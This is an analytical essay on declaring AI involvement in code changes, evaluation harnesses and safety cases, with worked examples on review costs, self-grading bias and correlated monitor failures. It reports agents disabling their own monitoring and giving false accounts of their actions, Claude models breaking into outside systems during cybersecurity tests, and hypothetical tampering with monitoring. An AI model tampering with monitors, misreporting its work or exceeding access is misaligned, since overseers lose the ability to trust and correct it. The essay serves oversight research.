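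Ghostty's public denouncement list has more lasting consequences. Ghostty's maintainers add people who submit bad work that is clearly AI-generated, and the list blocks all their future contributions. Other projects may use the list too, which could deter contributors who want one merged change for a CV and wouldn't care about a ban from a single project. Sharing the list also makes mistakes more harmful, because other projects can block someone on one maintainer's judgment without having seen the work. The requirement that the work be bad offers some protection, since a wrong guess about AI use shouldn't be enough to put a competent contributor on the list.

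The Requests maintainers avoid having to check declarations by making contributors remove AI co-author tags and take full ownership of every line. They also permanently ban accounts for bot-like behaviour such as mass pull requests, "whether they belong to a human or not". Maintainers can observe that behaviour without knowing who or what wrote the code.

This approach gives reviewers no warning about AI use and no record to search later. "Full ownership" also means little if a contributor disappears after the merge. The approach works best with regular contributors, who have a reputation to protect and will probably still be around when someone finds a fault.

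### Evidence on compliance

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, searched 14,785 repositories and found 1,292 "self-admissions" of AI use in 156 of them (1.1%). They had narrowed an initial pool of 258,216 repositories by filtering out projects without releases, with only one contributor or with little activity.

Even that figure is only a lower bound on AI use, mainly because a search for admissions misses anyone who used AI without mentioning it. Xiao and colleagues also took their sample in February 2024, before coding agents were common, and searched only for mentions of ChatGPT and Copilot. They checked commit messages, code comments and documentation, but not pull request descriptions, where maintainers now most often want declarations. They excluded projects created after ChatGPT's launch.

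The number of admissions is also a poor measure of individual honesty. One repository, the web interface of the cryptocurrency exchange PancakeSwap, accounts for 1,008 of them. Copilot had written descriptions for its pull requests, and developers reused these as commit messages, including a line crediting Copilot. The project's contribution guidelines didn't mention AI. More than three-quarters of the admissions came from a tool's automatic output, which suggests that defaults can produce far more disclosure than contributors do on their own. Some of the other 284 only discuss or regulate the use of AI.

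AI use has since become much more common. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that close to 30% of GitHub projects, and 76% of new ones, had adopted coding agents by early 2026. These figures can't be combined with counts of declarations to give a compliance rate, because a project that has adopted an agent may use it for one change or for thousands.

Some evidence suggests that written policies encourage disclosure. The study by Chen and colleagues that Rahman and colleagues cite found more disclosure in projects that had adopted AI policies, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports differences in code quality. But maintainers may write a policy because AI contributions are increasing, and that increase would produce more declarations even if contributors were no more honest. The extra declarations could also come mainly from careful contributors, whose work reviewers least need to be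 warned about.

To measure compliance properly, researchers would have to compare declarations with records of what the tools did. Xiao and colleagues point out that only the tools' vendors have detailed usage data, so open-source maintainers can't make this comparison. An AI developer whose staff program with its own model could make it, because the developer is also the vendor.

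## Declaring AI involvement in an AI developer's own code

If an AI developer copied Spec Kit's rule, most of its code changes would carry a declaration, because its own models already write most of its code. Reviewers would learn little from such a common label. But the developer runs the models and the tools its programmers use, so it could require much more detailed declarations than a volunteer project can and check them against its own records.

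### What the companies' figures count

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* says Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code (the code its working systems run on), while about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because a model can write every line of a change while a person directs it. By implication, about 12% of changes needed neither, though people may still have reviewed them. A person can also steer an agent closely without reading the code it writes.

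The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports a company-wide share, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, and says that human developers review the code. A blog post, *Google's 75% AI-Generated Code Claim Hides the Real Shift*, points out that Google has not explained whether it counts lines, suggestions, commits, pull requests or merged changes. The share can vary widely depending on the unit. If an agent submits one change of 900 lines and people submit nine changes of 100 lines each, AI has written 50% of the lines but only 10% of the changes.

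In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI had also charted researchers' daily use of agents in a September post, which Willison (2026) discussed and Kahn (2026) covered in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Usage figures don't show how much of the finished code came from AI, because some of that use goes into failed attempts.

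Meta has set targets using two other measures, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. As of late 2025, it wanted 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted". For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers in some teams to use AI for more than 75% of their committed code. If all engineers in a team produce the same amount of code, the team could exactly meet the second target with AI writing anywhere from 49% to 91% of its code.

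Anthropic's statement is the least specific. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists Anthropic among the companies that said in 2025 they were generating increasing amounts of their own code.

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, but they suggest that most code changes at leading AI developers now involve some help from AI.

### What a useful declaration contains

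If AI assists 95% of a company's changes, the earlier illustrative fault probabilities imply that the label "AI-assisted" raises a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 38.5% to 40%, which is too small an increase to justify reviewing the change differently.

An AI developer needs a declaration that distinguishes one AI-written change from another. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers expect full automation of AI research, which could leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others regard AI as one more software tool for researchers. ClickHouse's maintainers likewise regard AI as a programming tool. A company that sees AI this way could stop declaring its use, but a reviewer would still want to know if the agent had written both the code and the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.

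| Field | What it records | How a reviewer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact build, including unreleased ones | Recheck all changes from a build that later proves unreliable |
| Role | Whether the model produced the design, code, tests or description | Test the code independently if the model wrote its own tests |
| Unsupervised work | How long the model worked between human instructions, and how much of its output people edited | Look for decisions that no person made |
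| Review | Which people and models reviewed the change, and what each checked | Judge whether anyone independent has examined it |
| Use | Training, evaluation, monitoring, safeguards or something else | Estimate the damage a fault could do |

Among open-source projects, RustPython already requires the model version, and Ryabitsev's proposed kernel trailer would have recorded the AI's role. An AI developer can name the version more specifically, because an internal declaration can identify an unreleased build without revealing it to outsiders. The version also shows whether a model has worked on code that will test or monitor that same model, a conflict that rarely arises in open-source projects.

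A model's name is not enough to predict faults, because reliability also depends on the task. OpenAI's agents succeeded more than three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code that serves models. These are completion rates, and many failed attempts presumably never reach a reviewer. Still, a company with such records could estimate how reliable a given build is at each kind of task and show reviewers the estimate.

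Disclosing how much work was unsupervised may save less review time than one would expect. Suppose the 12% of changes made without human steering are faulty 60% of the time and the others 30%. In the earlier model of review effort, with k = 1, knowing which changes were unsteered saves a reviewer only 0.03 hours per change. If half of all changes were unsteered, the saving would be only 0.06 hours. The difference in fault rates could also be smaller, or even reversed, if companies mostly let agents work alone on routine jobs. The disclosure is more useful for showing a reviewer where to look, such as at a choice the agent made 40 minutes after its last instruction.

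What the code is used for matters much more, because it affects how serious a fault is. Training code shapes the model, evaluation code measures what it can do, monitoring code tracks how it behaves, and safeguards block harmful requests or actions. Faults in such code can be hard to notice. Customers complain when a payment page breaks, but a monitor that has stopped detecting dangerous actions raises fewer alarms, which staff could mistake for good behaviour by the model.

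Suppose that every change has a 40% chance of a fault. An undetected fault loses 10 hours in the 80% of changes that go into ordinary internal tools, and 100 hours in the 20% that go into training, evaluation, monitoring or safeguards. A reviewer who can't tell the two groups apart should spend 2.42 hours on each change. One who can should spend 1.39 hours on a change to an ordinary tool and 3.69 hours on any other change, an average of 1.85. Knowing the group saves about 34 minutes per change, while the label "AI-assisted" saves less than two minutes when 95% of changes carry it.

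Reviewers often know what a piece of code is for without a declaration, which reduces the benefit of declaring it. The benefit would be largest for shared code. A programmer might write a function that extracts a model's answers from a file to draw a chart, and another team might later use the same function to score a safety test. The first programmer couldn't have declared that use, so the company would have to identify it from records of which programs depend on which files, and update the declaration when those dependencies change.

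### Building the declaration from logs

Open-source maintainers rely on contributors to remember what they did and to be honest about it. An AI developer can record most of it automatically:

1. The agent works under its own account. The company's software logs the model build, the instructions, each edit and each command with its result.
2. When someone submits the change, the software matches the new lines to the sessions that produced them and marks any later human edits.
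3. It fills in the model, the role and the amount of unsupervised work from the log, and the use from the records of dependencies.
4. The responsible engineer adds what no log contains, such as which parts they understand well and which they have not checked.
5. The review system adds the reviewers, and blocks the merge if a required field is empty.

An AI developer can build the feature into its own tools, whereas Hashimoto had to wait for other companies' tools to support his similar plan for Ghostty. An engineer who has supervised several agents all day may not remember which one wrote a particular test, and with the log, they don't need to.

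Automatic records also protect the declaration from incentives that open-source projects rarely face. An engineer on a team with a target like Meta's has a reason to overstate how much code AI wrote, and may also want to overstate how carefully a person read it. The log can completely correct the first exaggeration but only partly correct the second, since it might show that a reviewer had a file open for ten minutes but not that they understood it.

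Logs have gaps too. The Decoder mentions a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code, a competitor's product. DeepMind could log what the tool does on DeepMind's machines, but Anthropic would hold the records of the model itself. An engineer may also ask a chatbot for a design and then type the code by hand. A change without a session log should therefore be marked "no record", because "human-written" would be a guess.

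Staff outside the team could check the engineers' own entries against the logs. If 2% of entries are false in a way the logs reveal, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Few volunteer projects could check even one entry this way. Full transcripts may contain confidential material, so the declaration would probably provide them through a restricted link.

The same records would support better company-wide figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and whether human oversight can keep pace. With log-based declarations, a company could count, for example, how many changes to its monitoring code no human had reviewed, which it couldn't learn from the share of new code that AI writes.

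### Reviewers inside the company

Reviewers at an AI developer are less free to refuse work than open-source maintainers are. A reviewer who holds up a change to an evaluation may delay a product launch that their own team has promised. An accurate declaration of AI involvement can still have no effect if nobody who reads it is free to refuse the change.

If the Microsoft experiment is a guide, individual engineers, at least, may have little to fear from declaring AI use. They have more reason to hesitate before writing an entry such as "I did not read the tests".

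Reviewers are also in short supply. Boonstra writes that the bottleneck in her team at Google's Office of the CTO has moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it (*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, 2026). Companies can relieve this bottleneck by having models review code, as agents already do for many AI-generated pull requests on GitHub. This may work well for ordinary mistakes, but it works less well if the reviewing model shares the misunderstanding that caused the fault, which is most likely when the same model wrote the code.

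Suppose the same model writes and reviews the code, and 30% of the faults come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares and never catches. If it catches 80% of the others, one review misses 44% of all faults. A second, independent review by the same model lowers this to about 33%, and further reviews by it can never bring the figure below 30%. If the second reviewer is instead a person who misses 40% of all faults, whatever their cause, only about 18% remain undetected. The person misses nearly as many faults as the model, so most of the improvement comes from catching different ones. These numbers are invented, and people who trust the model's approval may read less carefully than this assumes.

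The review field should therefore name the model and version of any AI reviewer, so that anyone can see whether the same model wrote the code. It should also record what human reviewers did. *Google's 75% AI-Generated Code Claim Hides the Real Shift* notes that Google has at different times said engineers "reviewed", "accepted" or "approved" AI-generated code. An engineer can accept a suggestion with one keystroke, so these words could describe very different amounts of checking.

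A company could set stricter rules for entries that cover evaluation, monitoring and safeguard code, such as requiring approval from a person outside the team and, if it uses AI reviewers, from a different model. This would restore some of the independence that open-source maintainers have, though the author and the outside reviewer would still work for the same company.

### Declarations written by the agent

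The easiest way to get a declaration is to have the agent write it, as SHAP's maintainers already do. The agent has just done the work and can describe it in more detail than most people would bother to. It can also explain why it chose one approach over another, which a list of commands doesn't show.

An agent may not know which build it is, and it can't see what a person edited after it finished. It may also claim to have done work it only intended to do. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October that, according to OpenAI, an agent had given a false account of its own actions. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it is reason enough for a company not to accept an agent's declaration without a log to back it, particularly for code that limits or measures what agents can do.

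The agent must not be able to edit that log, or the log would be no more reliable than the agent's own statements. A separate system should write it, under an account the agent can't use. The declaration should keep the agent's description separate from the recorded facts and label it as the agent's own. Software can compare the two where they overlap. If the agent states that it ran all the tests and the log contains no test command, the reviewer learns that the change may be untested and that the rest of the agent's description may be unreliable.

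### A change to an evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is software that gives a model tasks and scores its answers. Suppose a company uses one to measure how many of 400 hacking tasks its new model, B, can complete. The company will cite the score as safety evidence and requires stronger safeguards if the score reaches 18%. The harness sometimes crashes when a task runs out of time, so an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it, and the agent changes 120 lines of code.

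Under a yes-or-no rule, the declaration would read "AI-assisted", as it would for nearly every other change that week. A fuller one might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model B, build 14 | Session log |
| Role | Code, tests and description; the engineer chose the task | Session log |
| Unsupervised work | 52 minutes without human input; the engineer later edited 4 of the 120 lines | Session log and edit history |
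| Use | Evaluation: scores the hacking tasks for model B | Dependency records |
| Checks | New tests passed; nobody rescored earlier results | Session log |
| AI review | Model B, build 14, approved without comments | Review system |
| Human review | An engineer on the same team approved after 3 minutes | Review system |
| Engineer's statement | "I read the crash fix but not the scoring code" | Responsible engineer |
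| Agent's account | "Fixes a crash on timeouts. Scores are unaffected." | Agent |

Several entries would worry an outside reviewer. Model B wrote the code and its tests, reviewed them, and is also the model the harness measures. Neither engineer seems to have studied the scoring code. Nothing in the log supports the agent's claim that scores are unaffected, because nobody compared the old and new versions on the same results.

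The reviewer can make that comparison by rescoring a stored run in which model B solved 60 tasks, failed 240 and ran out of time on 100. The old harness left timeouts out of the total, so the score was 60 out of 300, or 20%. The new one counts them as failures, so the score is 60 out of 400, or 15%. The agent's fix lowers the model's score from above the company's threshold to below it.

The new scoring may be right. Counting a timeout as a failure is fair if model B used all its time and got nowhere, but not if the test machine stalled, because then the task didn't measure the model. Someone has to check the 100 timeouts to find out which happened, and the company shouldn't use the lower score to justify weaker safeguards until they have.

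## Declaring AI involvement in safety cases and audit evidence

The harness score in that example would go into a safety case, where readers would see the score but little of the work behind it. Models may do much of that work, from writing the test tasks to critiquing the finished argument. A useful declaration would show which parts models did and how much of the safety case depends on those parts.

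### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model is safe to release with certain safeguards. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why they together support the main one. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smallest claims. Safety-critical industries have used such structured arguments, also called assurance cases, for over fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

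Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model's reasoning is unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for it. The argument, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through claim by claim, divides the risk into three kinds. One is known misalignment. The other two are severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, either pervasive (appearing in a broad range of situations) or context-dependent (appearing only in narrow ones). The total risk is then:

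R = Σ pᵢhᵢuᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that misalignment of kind i occurs, hᵢ is the expected harm if it does, and uᵢ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

Eight numbered claims support the view that the terms are small or that the analysis covers enough. Claim 3, for instance, is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment of how the models behave. A reader therefore has to go down several levels from the overall verdict to reach any test results.

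A model could do any of the jobs along the way:

| Job | What a model may do | How its work could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test items | Invent the tasks or scenarios | It leaves out situations that would cause trouble |
| Running tests | Operate or repair the test software | A repair changes what the score counts |
| Probing for bad behaviour | Talk to the tested model and try to provoke it | It never tries the approach that would work |
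| Grading | Score answers or flag transcripts | It excuses mistakes it would make itself |
| Summarising | Reduce thousands of transcripts to a page | It drops the one strange case |
| Drafting the argument | Connect the evidence to the claim | Fluent wording covers a weak step |
| Reviewing the draft | Look for gaps and errors | It misses the gap that the drafting model missed |

A declaration of AI involvement should be tied to individual claims, because a general note that AI helped prepare the report would not help readers decide where to look. Claim 1 in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. A model's involvement in a test that supports Claim 1 therefore deserves more attention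 than the same involvement in a test that supports a minor sub-claim.

The declaration should also accompany the evidence when other documents reuse it. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to the August report for the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Readers have to consult both documents to learn how models contributed to that conclusion.

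### What Anthropic has declared

Anthropic has published several declarations of AI involvement in its safety evidence, although its practice does not show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind declare. The clearest is in the February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff used the model "extensively via Claude Code" to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests that measure it in this way.

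This would be a good declaration under Spec Kit's rule. It identifies the model, the tool and three kinds of work, and gives a rough idea of the extent. But it doesn't list the evaluations the model worked on, so a reader can't tell which results to examine more closely. It also doesn't state who checked the model's fixes.

Anthropic gave two reasons for not considering the risk significant. It thought that models trained with its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from an evaluation process that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model also argues that Opus 4.6 could not undermine its alignment assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks. This argument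 makes the circularity less of a problem, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

Neither reason covers honest mistakes. The agent in the harness example had no bad intentions, but its mistake still moved a score across a threshold. Anthropic did recognise a version of this problem when it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Models also do much of the probing and grading. The alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 used automated audits to examine thousands of transcripts, and Anthropic used Petri, its open-source auditing tool, to compare the model with other companies' models. In a Petri audit, one model sets up a situation and exchanges messages with the model under test, and another model scores the transcript. A declaration for such an audit should name all three models and their versions. If they belong to the same family, they may apply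 similar standards for what counts as bad behaviour.

Opus 4.6 later helped assess its own successor, Claude Mythos Preview. The reference page *Claude Opus 4.6* lists its roles in the successor's system card, including grader and transcript reviewer. Using an older model is reasonable if the alternative is for the new one to grade itself. But Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6, and a grader may not recognise subtle misbehaviour by a much more capable model.

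The August Risk Report is more specific about what a model did and what staff did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic discovered that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run for eleven months on its human feedback platforms, where contractors had generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, where testers deliberately seek harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

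Because Anthropic described each step, a reader can see where an error would matter. People read 92 transcripts, which was enough to remove false alarms among the most important ones but couldn't reveal anything Sonnet 5 had failed to flag. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would not have helped much, because dangerous ones are so rare. If staff had read 3,000 and found nothing, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% were dangerous, and 0.1% of 133 million is 133,000. It would have been more informative to add 100 invented conversations about biological weapons and count how many Sonnet 5 flagged.

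Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the risk assessment that covered it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It opened with a declaration of its own: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." Mythos 5 called the section candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

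- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that it could have described in general terms.

Anthropic published the review and called the criticisms fair. It added that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

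The criticisms are more useful than the praise because staff can check whether a data mechanism failed, no matter who pointed it out. But the verdict that the section is largely faithful depends on the reviewer's judgment of what matters, which a conflict of interest or a shared blind spot would affect.

### What outside reviewers declare

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's documents and begins its reviews by explaining the conditions under which it worked. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted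 any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Such statements help a reader judge who could have influenced the findings. A reviewer who uses a model to search transcripts or draft findings should declare it in the same place and name the model. If an outside reviewer relied on Claude to assess Claude, the review would reintroduce part of the conflict of interest it was meant to remove.

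Independent review is also less useful without access to the underlying evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Mythos 5, which had an obvious conflict of interest, had far more access when reviewing the same section because it could search Slack and the codebase.

METR had much better access, including to extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer's declaration should therefore cover what the reviewer could see as well as any help from AI.

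### Models that grade themselves and their relatives

Most readers of a safety case can't repeat the tests, and if a grader wrongly passes a dangerous model, the result looks the same as a safe model's. The grader's identity therefore matters more for a safety case than for ordinary code, which reviewers can run themselves.

Researchers have mostly studied this by asking models to judge the quality of answers. A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers too highly. This is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answer may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank a panel of other models gives the same answer. In this test, which used medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. The order of the answers and differences in how generously the judges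 scored didn't explain the result.

The size and even the direction of the bias can vary. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference ranged from −38% to +90% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and from −21% to +56% on a second dataset. Some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. If a developer declares that a model graded itself, readers have reason to doubt the score, but they can't tell whether it is too high or too low. For that, the developer would also have to report how the model's scores compare with other judges' scores on similar material.

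Hiding the author's name seems to do little to reduce self-preference. When the medical researchers revealed the names, the bias fell by about 8%. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken it, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective rubrics. Names can still matter in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own or another model's could bias the verdict in either direction, and *UDA* reports that real names reduced self-preference in large models but increased it in small ones.

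These results affect how reassuring Anthropic's own test of self-preference is. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the test measured whether Claude models rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had written them. The bias was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. This is good evidence that the two newer models mostly ignore the label, but weaker evidence that they judge Claude's work fairly, because a model could recognise and prefer familiar reasoning without any label.

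Using a different model from the same family may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies family preference with judges that never grade their own answers. It describes earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family, even with a rubric, and models that function similarly to them. This may be because judges prefer text they would have been likely to write themselves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* draws a more cautious conclusion about families, because its family calculation included the exact model under test and so can't show whether related models shared the preference.

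Developers may be able to reduce the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) made an early attempt by looking at the answers' style and the data used in later stages of training. Until such methods are reliable, a safety case should at least state which models judged which.

All of this research is limited as a guide to safety evidence, because preferring one's own medical answer is quite different from overlooking sabotage. A judge with a strong preference for its own prose might still report an obvious attempt to disable a monitor. The bias probably matters most in borderline cases, such as a transcript where the model edits a log file for a plausible-sounding reason. A claim that bad behaviour is very rare can depend on how the grader classifies a handful of such cases.

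There is less evidence about models reviewing whole arguments. *LLMs as Judges* sets out formal rules for reviewing assurance cases, turns them into prompts and has four language models apply them. It assesses whether the reviews are coherent, useful and informative, catalogues the problems and concludes that a human must remain involved. Current models would presumably produce better reviews than the four tested in 2025, but a model reviewing an assurance case about itself would still have a conflict of interest.

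### Three checks with one blind spot

Extra checks help little if they fail on the same cases, as in the earlier example of a model reviewing its own code. In a safety case, however, an automated audit, a scan of internal use and a review of the draft may look like quite different checks.

Suppose that each of three checks misses a certain problem 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a shared blind spot accounts for 5 of those 10 percentage points. In 5% of cases all three fail together. In the other 95%, each check must miss about 5.3% for its overall rate to remain 10%. The chance that all three miss the problem is then:

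0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%

This is 50 times the figure for independent checks, although each check is exactly as good as before.

| Checks | Chance that all of them miss the problem |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% |
| Three checks with the shared blind spot | 5.0% |
| Four checks with the shared blind spot | 5.0% |
| Two checks with the shared blind spot and one independent check | 0.5% |

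Adding a fourth check of the same kind barely reduces the risk, but replacing one of the three with an independent check that is no more accurate reduces it by about nine-tenths.

If a safety case mentions three separate checks, the true figure could be 0.1% or 5%, and readers can't tell which is more likely unless they know who or what did the checking. If one model did all three, they should assume the figure is closer to 5%. If a person and two models from different companies did one each, it is probably lower. Even then, the models may have learned the same mistakes from the same public text, and a person who reads a model's verdict first may simply agree with it.

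A developer can also measure the overlap by putting, say, 200 transcripts that contain known bad behaviour through all three checks and counting how many get past every one. On average, all three would miss 0.2 of the transcripts if the checks were independent, and 10 if they had the shared blind spot. Even three joint misses would be strong evidence that the checks are not independent. But people have to invent the bad behaviour or collect it from past cases, so the test can't reveal a blind spot that they share with the models.

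### A declaration for one claim

Suppose the company in the harness example makes this claim in its safety case: "When model B works as a coding agent inside the company, it tampers with its monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks." The evidence is a test with 10,000 simulated tasks, in which the company found four cases of tampering, or 0.04%. The declaration might look like this, with invented names and figures:

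| Job | Who or what did it | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Model A, the predecessor of model B, wrote 10,000 tasks from 40 staff outlines | Staff read 200 tasks |
| Running tests | Staff ran them; model B, build 14, fixed two crashes in the test software | An engineer from another team rescored stored results and found no change |
| Probing | None beyond the 10,000 tasks | Not applicable |
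| Grading | Model B, build 14, read every transcript and flagged 12 | Staff read all 12 and confirmed 4; they read 300 unflagged ones at random and found no tampering |
| Summary | Model A | The head of evaluations checked every figure against the logs |
| Argument | The head of evaluations | Not applicable |
| Review | Model A, then a researcher from another team | The researcher read the argument and the 12 flagged transcripts |
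| Known gap | Nobody has measured how often the grader misses tampering | Not applicable |
| Person who answers for the claim | Anna Berg, head of evaluations | Not applicable |

Most of the entries can come from logs like those used for code, but Berg's name can't, because a person has to accept responsibility. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic identified the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive as the people who answered for the release decision as a whole. For an assessor with a question about one test, it is more useful to name someone for each claim, much as the Linux kernel's sign-off does for each patch.

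The repair to the test software is of little concern here, even though model B made it, because an engineer checked what could have gone wrong and the scores stayed the same.

The grading is the weak point. Model B judged its own transcripts, and staff read only 312 of the 10,000. Finding no tampering in the 300 unflagged transcripts they read gives the claim little support, because the rate among all unflagged transcripts could still be about 1%. That would mean around 100 missed cases and a rate ten times the one claimed.

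An assessor can calculate what share of the tampering the grader must catch for the claim to hold. If the grader catches a share c, the four confirmed cases imply about 4/c in total. The claim allows fewer than 10, so c must be greater than 40%, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases. An assessor who thought a model would catch at least 80% of its own tampering would accept the claim, but one who had seen it judge its own borderline behavior acceptable might not. Without the declaration, neither would know to ask how much of its own tampering the model catches.

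The test items raise a similar but smaller concern. Model A wrote them from staff outlines, and staff read 2% of them. If model A tends to write items that model B easily recognises as tests, the company may have measured only how model B behaves when it recognises a test.

### When rerunning the test is worth more

Grading the transcripts with a second model could settle the question that the declaration raises. Suppose the company has another developer's model read all 10,000 transcripts, and staff confirm 10 cases of tampering among those it flags. Three of those 10 were already among the four known cases, so the total rises to 11 and the rate to 0.11%, which makes the claim false.

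The overlap also gives an estimate of how many cases both graders missed. Model B caught three of the other grader's 10 cases, which suggests that it catches about 30% of tampering. Its four confirmed cases would imply roughly 13 in total. This assumes that the graders' mistakes are independent. If they tend to miss the same cases, the true number is higher.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while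 collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

A declaration in July that an agent had done the searching would have been accurate and given readers a reason for caution. But it wouldn't have revealed the fourth incident, which was discovered because Anthropic had to assemble its records for someone else.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging but not very strong evidence that the scan was accurate, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. The second stage also relied on Claude again, so it might have repeated some earlier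 misjudgments, though the first stage looked for simple signs and so could at least fail in different ways.

Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. Anthropic did not notice the unintended internet access when it happened, and found it only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?" This is a fair question, and listing the models that did the monitoring would not answer it.

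Some faults in a safety case are unrelated to who or what prepared it, so declaring AI involvement would not reveal them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk as very low without considering the company's human feedback platforms, where the biological filters were off. The company later corrected the rating to low. Even a complete declaration of AI involvement in the report would not have mentioned the platforms, since nobody had thought to include them. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and development, and its original review did not find that the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR had to assess the argument itself to reach that judgment.

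Even good disclosure about a test can leave its main result hard to interpret. For Mythos 5.2, a judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. 43% scored at least 6, a score which meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure this awareness but objects that it gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the awareness might provide that estimate, but naming the judge would not.

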